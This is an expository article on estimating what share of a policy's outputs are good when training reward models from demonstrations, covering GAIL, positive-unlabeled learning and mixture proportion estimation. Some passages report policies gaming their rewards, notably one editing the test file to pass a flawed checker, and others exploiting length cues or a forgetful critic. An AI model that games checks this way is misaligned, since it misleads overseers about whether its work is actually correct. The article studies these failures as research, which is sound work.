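# Estimating what fraction of a policy's outputs are good when training a reward model

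## Reward models, policy samples and the share that is good

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing outputs, receiving a score for each and shifting towards the ones that scored well. The model being trained is called the *policy*. A policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation, which for a language model means a distribution over answers to a question. Sometimes a program can score the outputs, by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a key. Where no such program exists, developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score them. One training method needs only samples from the policy and a set of outputs known to be good, called *demonstrations* because they usually come from experts. The reward model learns to tell the two apart.

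Some of the policy's samples are good too, and usually more of them are as training goes on. The fraction that is good, called the *good share* α, affects how the reward model should treat those samples, but nobody observes it directly. Statisticians call it the class prior or the mixture proportion, and have built estimators that need no labels on the mixed sample.

### From a classifier to a reward

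Demonstrations are attractive because they are plentiful for tasks that rarely have automatic checkers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as tasks without a checker, and gives highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as an example of expert data that is still available.

The best-known recipe for turning demonstrations into a reward is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried out on nine simulated control tasks. A classifier D, the *discriminator*, takes an output x and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts D to make this loss small:

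L(D) = −E_{x∼P_E}[log D(x)] − E_{x∼P_π}[log(1 − D(x))]

Here P_E is the distribution of the demonstrations, P_π is the distribution of the policy's outputs, and E stands for an average. The first term is small when demonstrations get scores near 1, the second when policy samples get scores near 0. The policy then receives the reward

r(x) = −log(1 − D(x)),

which is 0.69 at D = 0.5, 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 4.6 at D = 0.99. A reinforcement-learning step makes high-reward outputs more likely, D trains again on fresh samples, and the two steps alternate. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that the reward shoots up as D nears 1, which can destabilise training, and they describe a variant that caps it.

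Language-model developers now run much the same loop. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the discriminator. This "judge" is given a question and an answer, but never the policy's reasoning. The policy's only reward is D, the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. The paper uses D without the logarithm, for stability.

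The labels are not standard across papers. Ho and Ermon give the *policy's* samples the high score and have the policy minimise a cost, log D. Replacing D with 1 − D makes minimising that cost the same as maximising the reward above. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses Ho and Ermon's form for the objective but gives the reward as −log(1 − D), so the reader has to replace D with 1 − D in one of them to make the two consistent.

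For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator has a simple form, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use to analyse a variant of their own:

D*(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_π(x)),

where the small p's are the probabilities of that particular output under the two distributions. D* depends only on how much more often x turns up among demonstrations than among policy samples. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. If the policy matches the expert exactly, D* is one half everywhere. Ho and Ermon showed that, against this best discriminator and apart from a term that rewards randomness, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between itself and the expert, a distance that reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. GAIL aims at imitation, then. Whether imitation is what the developer wanted is a separate matter.

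### What counts as good

The good share, α, is defined only relative to the *intended standard*, the written rule that decides whether an output counts as good. Changing that rule can change α greatly.

Suppose a policy answers competition maths questions with worked solutions, and a mathematician grades 200 of them. In 120, the argument is complete and valid and the answer is right. Of those, 70 are also clear enough for a good secondary-school student to follow. A second mathematician, who isn't told who wrote them, attributes 20 of those 70 to an expert. The good share of this batch is 0.60 if the standard is "correct", 0.35 if it is "correct and clear", and 0.10 if it is "indistinguishable from an expert".

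Each of these phrases needs a more precise definition than it seems to. "Correct" could refer to the final answer or to the whole argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 machine-written proofs graded by humans, found that requiring a valid proof as well as a correct final answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The gap may be smaller for newer models, but the rule still has to specify one meaning.

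Whether a proof is clear depends on the reader. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared only correct solutions and still found Gemini 3.1 Pro's to be 3.5 times more verbose than necessary on average. Most of their quality measures correlated only weakly with accuracy. They decline to call the shorter proof better in general, since an expert may want the compressed argument and a novice the long one. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case, a lengthy proof that passes verification but that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted for it. That proof counts as good only under a standard that ignores clarity.

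Whether generated text is indistinguishable from real text depends on the evaluator. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write grant abstracts, then showed evaluators a real abstract beside a generated one. Biomedical researchers mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time, while a panel of five language models did so only 35% of the time. If the policy imitated real abstracts perfectly, evaluators could only guess and this "fooling rate" would be 50%, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half the outputs are good. To serve as a standard, indistinguishability has to be defined as a rule that a named judge applies to single outputs.

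Real counts show that many outputs can meet one standard while far fewer meet a stricter version of it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. They compared each proof with the one in Heath's English translation, using an AI judge to sort the results.

| Standard | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
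|---|---|---|
| No error in the proof | 465 (100%) | 465 (100%) |
| Also follows the same line of argument as Heath's | 431 (93%) | 304 (65%) |
| Also cites exactly the same earlier results as Heath's | 28 (6%) | 9 (2%) |

The lower rows are only proxies for clarity and similarity to expert work. A proof that takes a different route can be perfectly clear, and a second human expert would not reproduce Heath's citations either. Still, the share of the same 465 proofs that is good is 1 or 0.02, depending on which row defines "good", and the two models tie on the first row but differ widely on the second.

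Running GAIL unmodified in effect makes similarity to the expert the standard for a good output. Xu and Denil object that this is seldom the real aim. They argue that the point of most imitation problems is to complete the task, so demonstrations should count as examples of success and the classifier should separate success from failure. Damani and colleagues use both standards for bug fixing, where a patch can pass every test and still be of little use because it rewrites the whole function. Unit tests check whether the patch is correct, a discriminator scores how human it looks, and the reward is the product of the two. This is sensible when a checker covers part of the standard, because the discriminator then has less to judge.

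### The mixture, and which parts of it one can sample

Once there is a standard, the policy's outputs split into two groups:

P_π = αP₊ + (1 − α)P₋

P₊ is the distribution of the policy's good outputs, and P₋ is the distribution of its bad ones. A sample from P_π comes from P₊ with probability α and from P₋ with probability 1 − α, but we don't observe which of the two it came from.

Samples from P_π are easy to get by running the policy, while samples from P_E come as a fixed set of demonstrations. Sampling from P₊ or P₋ separately requires someone to grade outputs, which an estimator is meant to avoid. α depends on both the policy and the set of questions. Harder questions lower it even if the policy stays the same, so demonstrations and policy samples should answer the same questions. If the samples come from a replay buffer, which stores outputs from earlier versions of the policy (as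 in Xu and Denil), α is the good share of the buffer, which will lag behind the good share of an improving policy's current outputs.

Training a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture is called *positive-unlabeled (PU) learning*. Medical records are a standard example in Bekker and Davis's (2020) survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. A diagnosis marks a patient as having a disease, but a patient without a diagnosis may or may not have it. Such data can come from a single sample in which a few of the positives are labelled, or from two independent samples, one of positives and one of unlabelled examples. Bekker and Davis call the second arrangement the case-control scenario. Reward learning fits this scenario, with demonstrations as the positive sample and policy outputs as the unlabelled one.

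If a dataset contains 1,000 demonstrations, all good, and 1,000 policy samples, 600 of them good, the policy's good share is 0.6 but the good share of the pooled data is 0.8. A method designed for a single sample estimates the pooled figure. Bekker and Davis advise checking which scenario a piece of software is designed for before using it.

Most PU methods also assume *representative positives*, meaning that P_E = P₊. (The PU literature calls this "selected completely at random" because every positive has the same chance of being labeled.) In reward learning, this means that the demonstrations look like the policy's own good outputs in every respect the classifier can detect, including length, method and phrasing. This is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends largely on the standard for "good". If the standard is "correct", the assumption fails for the Euclid proofs. Li and colleagues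 found that about 40% of the citations in the models' proofs are to definitions, postulates and common notions, against 13% in the human proofs, even though both sets of proofs are sound. If the standard is "indistinguishable from an expert", the assumption comes much closer to holding by construction, but α then measures imitation. The demonstrations must also meet the standard themselves, and an upvoted answer, for example, can be wrong.

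Even if the positives are representative, the two samples determine α only if a further condition, irreducibility, holds. Irreducibility means that the distribution of bad outputs is not a mixture that includes the distribution of good outputs.

### The share, the probability and the setting

The good share describes a whole distribution. The probability that one given output is good describes a single x, and Bayes' rule connects them:

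P(good | x) = α p₊(x) / p_π(x)

The standard either passes or fails a finished solution, so this probability depends on what the classifier can detect. Suppose it can detect only whether a solution ends by checking its answer, and that 30% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones do. With α = 0.6, a fifth of the policy's solutions contain a check (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20), and the probability that one of these is good is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. For the rest, the probability is 0.42/0.80, or about 0.53. Both differ from α, but their average, weighted by the share of solutions in each group, equals α.

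The discriminator's score is something else again. With representative positives, and equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples in training, the best discriminator gives solutions with a check 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6 and the others about 0.47. Converting a score into a probability takes α:

P(good | x) = α D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))

Bou and colleagues' multiplication task shows that a judge's score can be far from the share of outputs that are good. Their policy ended up with about 95% of its products correct, while the judge's accuracy at telling reference answers from generated ones fell towards 50%, the level of guessing. Using a typical score of one half as an estimate of the good share would have been too low by about 45 percentage points.

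The *assumed share*, η, is the number entered into a PU loss, which treats the policy's samples as a mixture of good and bad rather than as all bad. Xu and Denil define η as the true class prior but also tune it like any other setting. In their robot lifting task, η = 0.5 worked best. They held η fixed throughout training, though they noted that the true share should rise as the policy improves. The 0.5 is the value that trained the best policy, not a measurement of α, even if the two are close.

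People use α for different purposes. Whoever trains the reward model needs it to choose η and so to weight the loss. Someone who uses the discriminator to accept or reject outputs, perhaps to filter solutions for a dataset, needs it to set the threshold. From the conversion above, an output is more likely good than bad once D* exceeds 1/(1 + 2α), which is 0.45 when α is 0.6 but 0.71 when α is 0.2. A team without a checker may track α as the nearest thing it has to an accuracy curve, to see whether the policy is improving by the written standard or only getting more reward. This last use is the least sensitive to error, because an estimate that is always 0.1 too high still shows the trend, whereas the whole error carries over into a threshold or a loss weight.

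## What goes wrong when every policy sample is labelled bad

GAIL's loss pushes the score of every policy sample towards 0, including samples that meet the intended standard. A good output treated as bad in this way is a *false negative*. False negatives are few early in training because the policy rarely succeeds, but when 80% of its outputs are good, there are four false negatives for every true negative.

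Labelling every policy sample bad does little harm when data is unlimited and the positive examples are representative, because the classifier still ranks outputs by how likely they are to be good. Problems arise when data is limited or when features reveal where an output came from. The harm also depends on the developer's aim. If the developer wants the policy to match the demonstrators in every respect, "policy" is the correct label for these samples.

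### The best classifier under all-negative labelling

Suppose that P_E = P₊ and that each training batch holds as many demonstrations as policy samples. Write q for P(good | x). Solving the earlier conversion from score to probability, q = αD*(x) / (1 − D*(x)), for the score gives

D*(x) = q / (q + α),

and the GAIL reward becomes

−log(1 − D*(x)) = log(1 + q/α).

(If a batch holds k policy samples for each demonstration, kα takes the place of α in both.)

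An output that is certain to be bad has q = 0, so it scores 0 and earns 0 whatever α is. The score and reward of an output that is certain to be good fall as the policy improves:

| Good share α | Score of a certainly good output | Its reward | Loss that judging quality can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 11% |
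| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0% |

Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.8, the same perfect answer loses two thirds of its reward. But the ranking survives, because q/(q + α) rises with q for any fixed α. Someone who uses the score only to pick the best of several answers loses nothing. The policy loses little either. Reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models commonly sample several answers to a question and subtract the group's average reward, and some then divide by the group's spread, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage. (It would also magnify any noise in the scores. Cai and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both leave the division out.)

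In this ideal case, only a fixed cut-off fails, because the right threshold depends on α. When α is 0.8, a rule that accepts scores above 0.5 rejects an output with a 75% chance of being good.

### Why the ranking fails in practice

The last column of the table shows that distinguishing good samples from bad reduces the loss less as the fraction of good policy samples, α, increases. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every sample has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. One that separates good from bad perfectly, but has no information about source, can reach a loss of (1 + α)log(1 + α) − α log α. This is 0.34 when α is 0.1, a reduction of about three quarters, but 1.24 when α is 0.8, a reduction of only a ninth. To lower the loss any further, the classifier has to separate demonstrations from policy samples that are just as good.

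If the positives are representative, no general feature separates them from good policy samples. But a large network can still memorise a few thousand demonstrations and score those exact texts near 1 and everything else, including the good policy samples, near 0. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) describes how, against a perfect agent, the discriminator can reduce its loss only by overfitting to irrelevant details of the demonstrations, and successful episodes may end up with rewards as low as failed ones.

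Real demonstrations usually differ systematically from the policy's good outputs too, and then the ranking can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that 90% of the demonstrations but only 10% of the policy's solutions end with the phrase "as required", which has nothing to do with quality. The ratio of p_E to p_π, which would otherwise be q/α, is then 9q/α for solutions with the phrase and q/(9α) for those without it. With α = 0.8, a solution that is certainly good but lacks the phrase scores 0.12, while one that has the phrase and only a 40% chance of being good scores 0.82. Any solution that has the phrase and more than a 1 in 81 chance of being good scores higher than a certainly good one without the phrase.

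That reversal happens at every α, since it comes from unrepresentative positives. But α changes how much the classifier gains from detecting the phrase compared with judging quality. Detecting only the phrase removes 53% of the loss at any α. Judging quality perfectly removes more than that when α is 0.1 and far less when α is 0.8. Quality is also much harder to learn than a two-word phrase. So as the policy improves and α rises, the reward model becomes more likely to rely on superficial cues.

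A classifier can also identify sources well but rank the policy's own outputs poorly. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the answers of a smaller policy, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained one on answers written for adults and another on answers written for children. On held-out data, a random demonstration outscored a random policy answer 83% of the time for the adult discriminator and 91% for the child one. They then used each discriminator to choose the best of 16 policy answers and had a language model compare that choice with another of the 16 picked at random. The chosen answer won 54% of the decided comparisons for adults, which is within sampling error of 50%, and 63% for children. They note that the 16 candidates were often similar, which left less to choose between. That probably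 explains part of the gap, but telling two sources apart is also a different task from ranking answers from one source.

A discriminator can often identify the policy's samples by their length. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on the raw text of stories instead of summaries of their plot and style, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the story judge gave them lower rewards.

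### Taking the good outputs out of the negatives

The clearest experiments on false negatives date from 2018 and 2020 and used small networks in grid worlds. Their percentages won't carry over to language models, but the experiments isolate the effect of the labels, which is hard to do when no program can check which outputs are good.

Żołna and colleagues used BabyAI, a simulated room in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key" and sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. The discriminator takes the instruction and the complete episode as input, and the agent receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at the end. The experiment compared ordinary GAIL with a version that added *oracle filtering*, the researchers' term for using the environment's success signal to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negatives. The agent never received that signal, so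 the two versions differed only in which policy episodes counted as bad.

They ran each version three times with three sizes of demonstration set. The largest set had as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning (supervised copying of the expert) needed to exceed 99% success. The other two were 8 and 64 times smaller. The last column of this table gives their remedy, which needs no success signal.

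| Task | Demonstrations (approx.) | GAIL | Successes removed | Fake conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal: go to an object | 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| | 15,600 | 86.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| PickupLoc: find an object by its location | 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| | 44,000 | 90.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| PutNextLocal: put one object beside another | 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
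| | 31,000 | 80.8% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

Removing the false negatives raised success in every row. On GoToLocal, the gain was 47 points with the smallest demonstration set, 13 with the middle one and 1 with the largest, as expected if the damage comes from overfitting to a limited set of demonstrations. GAIL, which adds a learned reward, did worse than behavioural cloning on the same data in seven of the nine rows. On a fourth task, in which the instruction is always to go to a red ball, success with the smallest set was 78.5% with GAIL and 99.7% with filtering.

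PutNextLocal is the exception. Filtering helped, but even with 250,000 demonstrations, success stayed below the 99% that Żołna and colleagues count as solving a task, so false negatives can't have been the only obstacle. (They write that filtering solves every level with an eighth of the data that cloning needs, but their own figures for this level don't match that claim.)

#### Discarding the highest scores

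Oracle filtering requires knowing which outputs are good, and someone who knows that has little need for a learned reward. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) had already tried a substitute that uses the reward model's own scores, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. Their agent moves blocks around a grid to satisfy one of 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward model scores one state at a time and is trained with examples of finished arrangements as positives and states the agent has visited as negatives. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in a state that scores above 0.5.

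By the formula above, a state that certainly satisfies the instruction scores 1/(1 + α), which is only just over 0.5 once most visited states are good. A slight underestimate then puts the score below the threshold and changes the reward from 1 to 0.

The AGILE method ranks the visited states by score, discards the top fraction as probable false negatives and trains the reward model on the rest. The fraction it keeps, ρ, is called the anticipated negative rate. The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards three quarters of the policy's states. At that setting, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5% and the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance and the reward model's accuracy began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

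In effect, 1 − ρ is the assumed share of good states in the buffer, here 0.75. Such a high share is plausible because an agent that earns a reward at every step in a goal state has reason to get there early and stay, which fills the buffer with good states. But Bahdanau and colleagues chose the value by tuning and kept it fixed. At the start of training, when almost every state is bad, discarding three quarters of the states removes the near misses that would be most useful for training the reward model. They report that 20–50% of the reward model's early positive judgements could be wrong, depending on ρ, and suggest that these errors may even have helped by giving the agent easier goals at first.

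The heuristic is riskier for a language model. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score highly, and some of those will be bad outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model. The heuristic discards these because they rank highest, so the reward model never trains on its worst mistakes.

#### Fake conditioning

Żołna and colleagues' remedy, *fake conditioning*, pairs every policy episode with a different, randomly drawn instruction and uses the resulting pairs as negatives. For example, if the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did so, the episode is a success, but it is almost certainly a failure when paired with "go to the green ball". The positives are still demonstrations with their true instructions. The discriminator can't reduce its loss by recognising the agent's habits alone, because the negatives are bad due to the mismatch between behaviour and instruction.

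The method has two weaknesses. The discriminator has to score the agent's episodes with their real instructions, but it never trains on them. It may also identify a fake from something other than the behaviour, such as the lack of a green ball in the room. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, trained to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. The table's last column shows the results for this combination. Without the second discriminator, success rates with the smallest sets were 90.3%, 89.5% and 91.4% on the three tasks, still far above GAIL.

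They also tried replacing the second discriminator just described with one that ignores the instruction and separates the agent's episodes from the expert's, which again labels every agent episode as bad. Although this discriminator supplied only half of the reward, success with the smallest sets fell to 64.2%, 85.3% and 59.4%, which undid much of the gain.

Fake conditioning did better than the oracle on PutNextLocal, by 98.2% to 66.7% with the smallest set. This is probably because its negatives are competent episodes that do the wrong thing, whereas filtering leaves only the agent's failures. But the approach needs both many different goals and wrong pairings that are hard to spot. With a language model, an answer to a different question is usually off topic from the first line, so a classifier can learn to detect that without learning much about which answers are correct.

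### Critics for language models

Cai and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used a language model as the reward model. Their first design, which they call a critic, reads a question and one answer, reasons, and then labels the answer "expert" or "policy". The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert".

As the policy's answers approach the expert's, the critic has less evidence for telling them apart, and it has no reference answer to compare with. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the critic can do no better than chance. A discriminator that outputs a probability would then give every answer about 0.5, which is uninformative but harmless, because equal rewards don't push the policy in any direction. A critic that outputs a verdict gives a random half of the answers 1 and the rest 0. This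 is the largest variance a reward between 0 and 1 can have, and none of it reflects quality. Cai and colleagues observed this instability in training.

The RARO method shows the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic either picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On RARO's mathematics task, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy a reward of 0.6. A critic that picks correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p, so it does better to declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. Guessing is right only half the time, so the critic has reason to pick an answer only when it has real evidence. A policy answer as good as the expert's then gets a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random.

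They tested each component by removing it, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Without the tie verdict | 38.6% |
| Without the pairwise comparison | 36.9% |
| Without the critic's reasoning | 35.9% |
| Without the store of old answers | 35.4% |

For comparison, supervised training on the demonstrations reached 35.7%, and reinforcement learning with a real answer checker reached 50.9%. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point drop from removing the tie verdict could be chance. The evidence for the pairwise comparison is somewhat better, because removing it lowered the score by 4.4 points and made the policy's reward more erratic during training. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time and the policy stopped learning.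 Without the store of old answers, which supplies half of the critic's training examples, the policy's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten.

The critic's tie rate levelled off at about 70% after some 150 steps. This can't be an estimate of the share of good policy outputs, because it measures how often the critic fails to distinguish the policy's answer from the expert's, which depends on the critic's ability as much as on the policy's. The finished policy answered only 41% of test questions correctly. Unless the training questions were much easier, many ties paired a correct expert answer with a wrong policy answer, and the policy received a reward of 0.6 for those too.

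Even so, the method works well overall. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.5% on DeepMath, while the best alternative scored 49.3% without a checker and 66.2% with one. Training was less stable on poetry, where the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, although the poems improved overall.

Another response is to relabel the policy's answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that labelling all expert solutions positive and all policy solutions negative teaches a classifier style instead of reasoning quality. They label a policy solution positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and negative otherwise. They also insert errors into expert solutions and add the results to the negatives. The positives and negatives then both contain text from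 both sources, so source alone no longer predicts the label.

A policy trained on the resulting reward beat supervised training in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three reward designs in each. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, one model got 85.8% right, compared with 70.1% after supervised training. The method compares final answers with reference answers, as most automatic checkers for mathematics do, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as free of external verifiers. It is therefore no help with tasks that have no reference answer, such as writing an essay or a research plan. They acknowledge that it also counts a solution as good if it reaches the right answer by a bad argument.

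### When "policy" is the right label

All of these remedies assume that the discriminator should measure quality. If the aim is instead to match the demonstrators' distribution, the label records who produced the output. Labelling a policy sample "policy" is then correct however good the sample is, so there are no false negatives to remove. If the discriminator does no better than chance, that is a sign that the policy has matched the demonstrators.

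Wiliński and colleagues take this position and accept that the reward signal necessarily weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations. Their discriminator uses eight measured properties of an answer, including its length and a language model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. In one experiment, they taught a 3-billion-parameter model to copy 4,000 demonstrations, then trained it further using the discriminator's score.

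A discriminator that was trained once and then frozen gave longer answers higher scores, so the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, a demonstration outscored a policy answer only 8% of the time. When the discriminator was repeatedly retrained on fresh policy samples, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the rate at which demonstrations outscored them stayed near 54%. The policy trained with the retrained discriminator won 85.8% of decided comparisons with the original model, and the one trained with the frozen discriminator won 58.1%.

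Retraining works here because every policy sample is labelled negative. Once overlong answers become common in the policy's output and remain rare among demonstrations, length starts to lower an answer's reward. AGILE's heuristic would have discarded those answers as probable successes, and any method for sparing good outputs risks losing this correction. When Wiliński and colleagues left length out of the eight properties, retraining made almost no difference (84.6% against 83.7%), so nearly all of its benefit in this experiment came from correcting the length shortcut.

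Damani and colleagues go further and train their discriminator with only policy outputs that pass the verifier as negatives. This is the reverse of oracle filtering, which keeps only the failures. By the verifier's standard, every negative in their training set is a false negative. This corresponds to α = 1 in the first table, where judging quality removes none of the loss and the discriminator can learn only differences of source. They intend this, because they use the discriminator only to learn style. Its score is multiplied by the verifier's 0 or 1, so it has no effect on outputs that fail, and training on failures would only train it to detect obvious errors.

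They tested the method, called VARL, on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** Accuracy on 500 Python programs rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone as reward. Training on the tests alone produced wholesale rewrites, while VARL's patches stayed close to human ones in size.
- **Stories.** The share of comparisons won against human-written stories rose from 2% to 22%. Using only a judge's preference as the reward did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of the human ones.
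- **Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed checker.** The policy could pass by editing the test file. Training on the checker alone led it to do so more than 96% of the time. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

The puzzle results are the best argument for labelling by source. Outputs that edit the test file pass the flawed checker, so a filter based on that checker would have counted them as successes and removed them from the negatives. VARL kept them in. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, and Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator could use it to identify the policy's outputs. It helped that only about 10% of the demonstrations contained the trick, but a policy rewarded for matching demonstrations has no incentive to cheat less than the people or models it copies.

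Labelling every policy sample bad also gives a policy no reason to outperform the demonstrators. An output better than anything they produce is rare among demonstrations, so it scores close to 0, as a poor output does. Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone, without the verifier and with every policy sample as a negative. This did little for correctness. On bug fixing, the patches became small and human-looking, but accuracy did not improve.

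Labelling every policy sample as bad therefore suits a developer who judges outputs by resemblance, or who has something else to check correctness. A developer who judges outputs by correctness and has no such check needs to keep good policy samples from counting as bad without knowing which ones they are. Xu and Denil's PU loss does this, but it requires a value for the fraction of policy samples that are good.

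## Deciding whether the share can be recovered at all

Without a checker, a developer has only the demonstrations and the policy's own samples to estimate α from. However large these two samples are, they determine only an upper limit on α. Whether α equals that limit depends on what the policy's bad outputs look like, and nobody has a separate sample of those.

Assume for now that the demonstrations are representative, so that P_E = P₊. Real demonstrations usually need some work before this is roughly true, but the difficulty remains even when it is exactly true.

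### Many shares fit the same data

Suppose a classifier can tell apart three kinds of solution to a competition problem: those that cite a known theorem for the main step, those that prove the step in full, and those that skip it. Half of the demonstrations cite a theorem and half give a full proof, so P₊ = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Of the policy's bad solutions, 20% cite a theorem that doesn't apply, none gives a full proof and 80% skip the step, so P₋ = (0.2, 0, 0.8). If 60% of the policy's solutions are good, its output as a whole is

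P_π = 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.4 × (0.2, 0, 0.8) = (0.38, 0.30, 0.32).

The developer can measure P_π and P₊, but not the 0.6 or P₋. To try out a candidate for α, one subtracts that share of the demonstrations' distribution from the policy's and rescales the remainder so that it adds up to 1. The remainder is what the bad outputs would have to look like:

| Candidate share | Bad outputs that cite a theorem | that prove the step | that skip it |
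|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 21% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 10% | −17% | 107% |

The last row is impossible, because no distribution has negative entries. The other three reproduce the policy's output exactly, and so does every share between 0 and 0.6. In general, for any δ between 0 and α,

P_π = (α − δ)P₊ + (1 − α + δ)P′₋, where P′₋ = [(1 − α)P₋ + δP₊] / (1 − α + δ).

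This moves a quantity δ of good outputs into the "bad" component and leaves the total unchanged. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) makes the same point about a mirror-image problem, in which the known sample consists of normal items and the unlabelled one contains some novelties. There, one can't rule out the case where everything in the unlabelled sample is a novelty. For a reward model, that case is δ = α, where every policy sample is bad, so no amount of unlabelled data could show that labelling them all negative is wrong.

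Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, use an extreme example to show how much error can result from not knowing α, the share of the policy's outputs that are good. If a classifier can't tell any outputs apart, demonstrations and policy samples look identical to it whether α is 80% or 20%. The best rule is to accept everything in the first case and reject everything in the second, which gives a 20% error rate in both. A learner that doesn't know α can't tell which rule to use, and choosing the wrong one gives an 80% error rate.

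### The largest share that fits

The cut-off of 0.6 in the table is the *maximum proportion*, κ*, the largest share of P_E that P_π could contain. It equals the smallest ratio between the two distributions:

κ* = inf P_π(A) / P_E(A),

over all sets A of outputs with P_E(A) above zero. ("Inf" is the infimum, which allows for a ratio that gets ever closer to its lowest value without reaching it.) In the example, the ratio is 0.38/0.5 = 0.76 for solutions that cite a theorem and 0.30/0.5 = 0.60 for full proofs.

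Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues give a short proof in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). Let γ be the smallest ratio of P_π(A) to P_E(A) over sets A. Then P_π − γP_E is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives a proper distribution for the remainder, so a share of γ is possible. For any t larger than γ, some set A has P_π(A) below tP_E(A). The remainder would be negative on that set, so a share of t is impossible.

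The relation between κ* and α follows by putting the mixture into the ratio. With P_E = P₊,

P_π(A) / P_E(A) = α + (1 − α) · P₋(A) / P₊(A).

Only the last fraction depends on A, so the left side is smallest where that fraction is smallest. By the same proof, the smallest value of P₋(A)/P₊(A) is the largest share of P₊ that P₋ contains. Call it β. Then

κ* = α + (1 − α)β.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, 2020) and Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, 2023) both derive this formula. Yao and colleagues observe that the popular estimators that assume no particular shape for the distributions all estimate κ*. These estimators therefore recover α when β is zero. Otherwise they overstate it by (1 − α)β, and more data doesn't remove this error.

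Suppose that the policy in the example trains for longer and learns to write full-looking proofs with a hidden error. These make up a tenth of its bad solutions, so P₋ = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The good share is still 0.6. The policy's output becomes (0.38, 0.34, 0.28), and the smallest ratio is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. The formula gives the same value, since β is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The estimate has gone up by eight points because some bad solutions now look like good ones, although the policy solves only as many problems as before.

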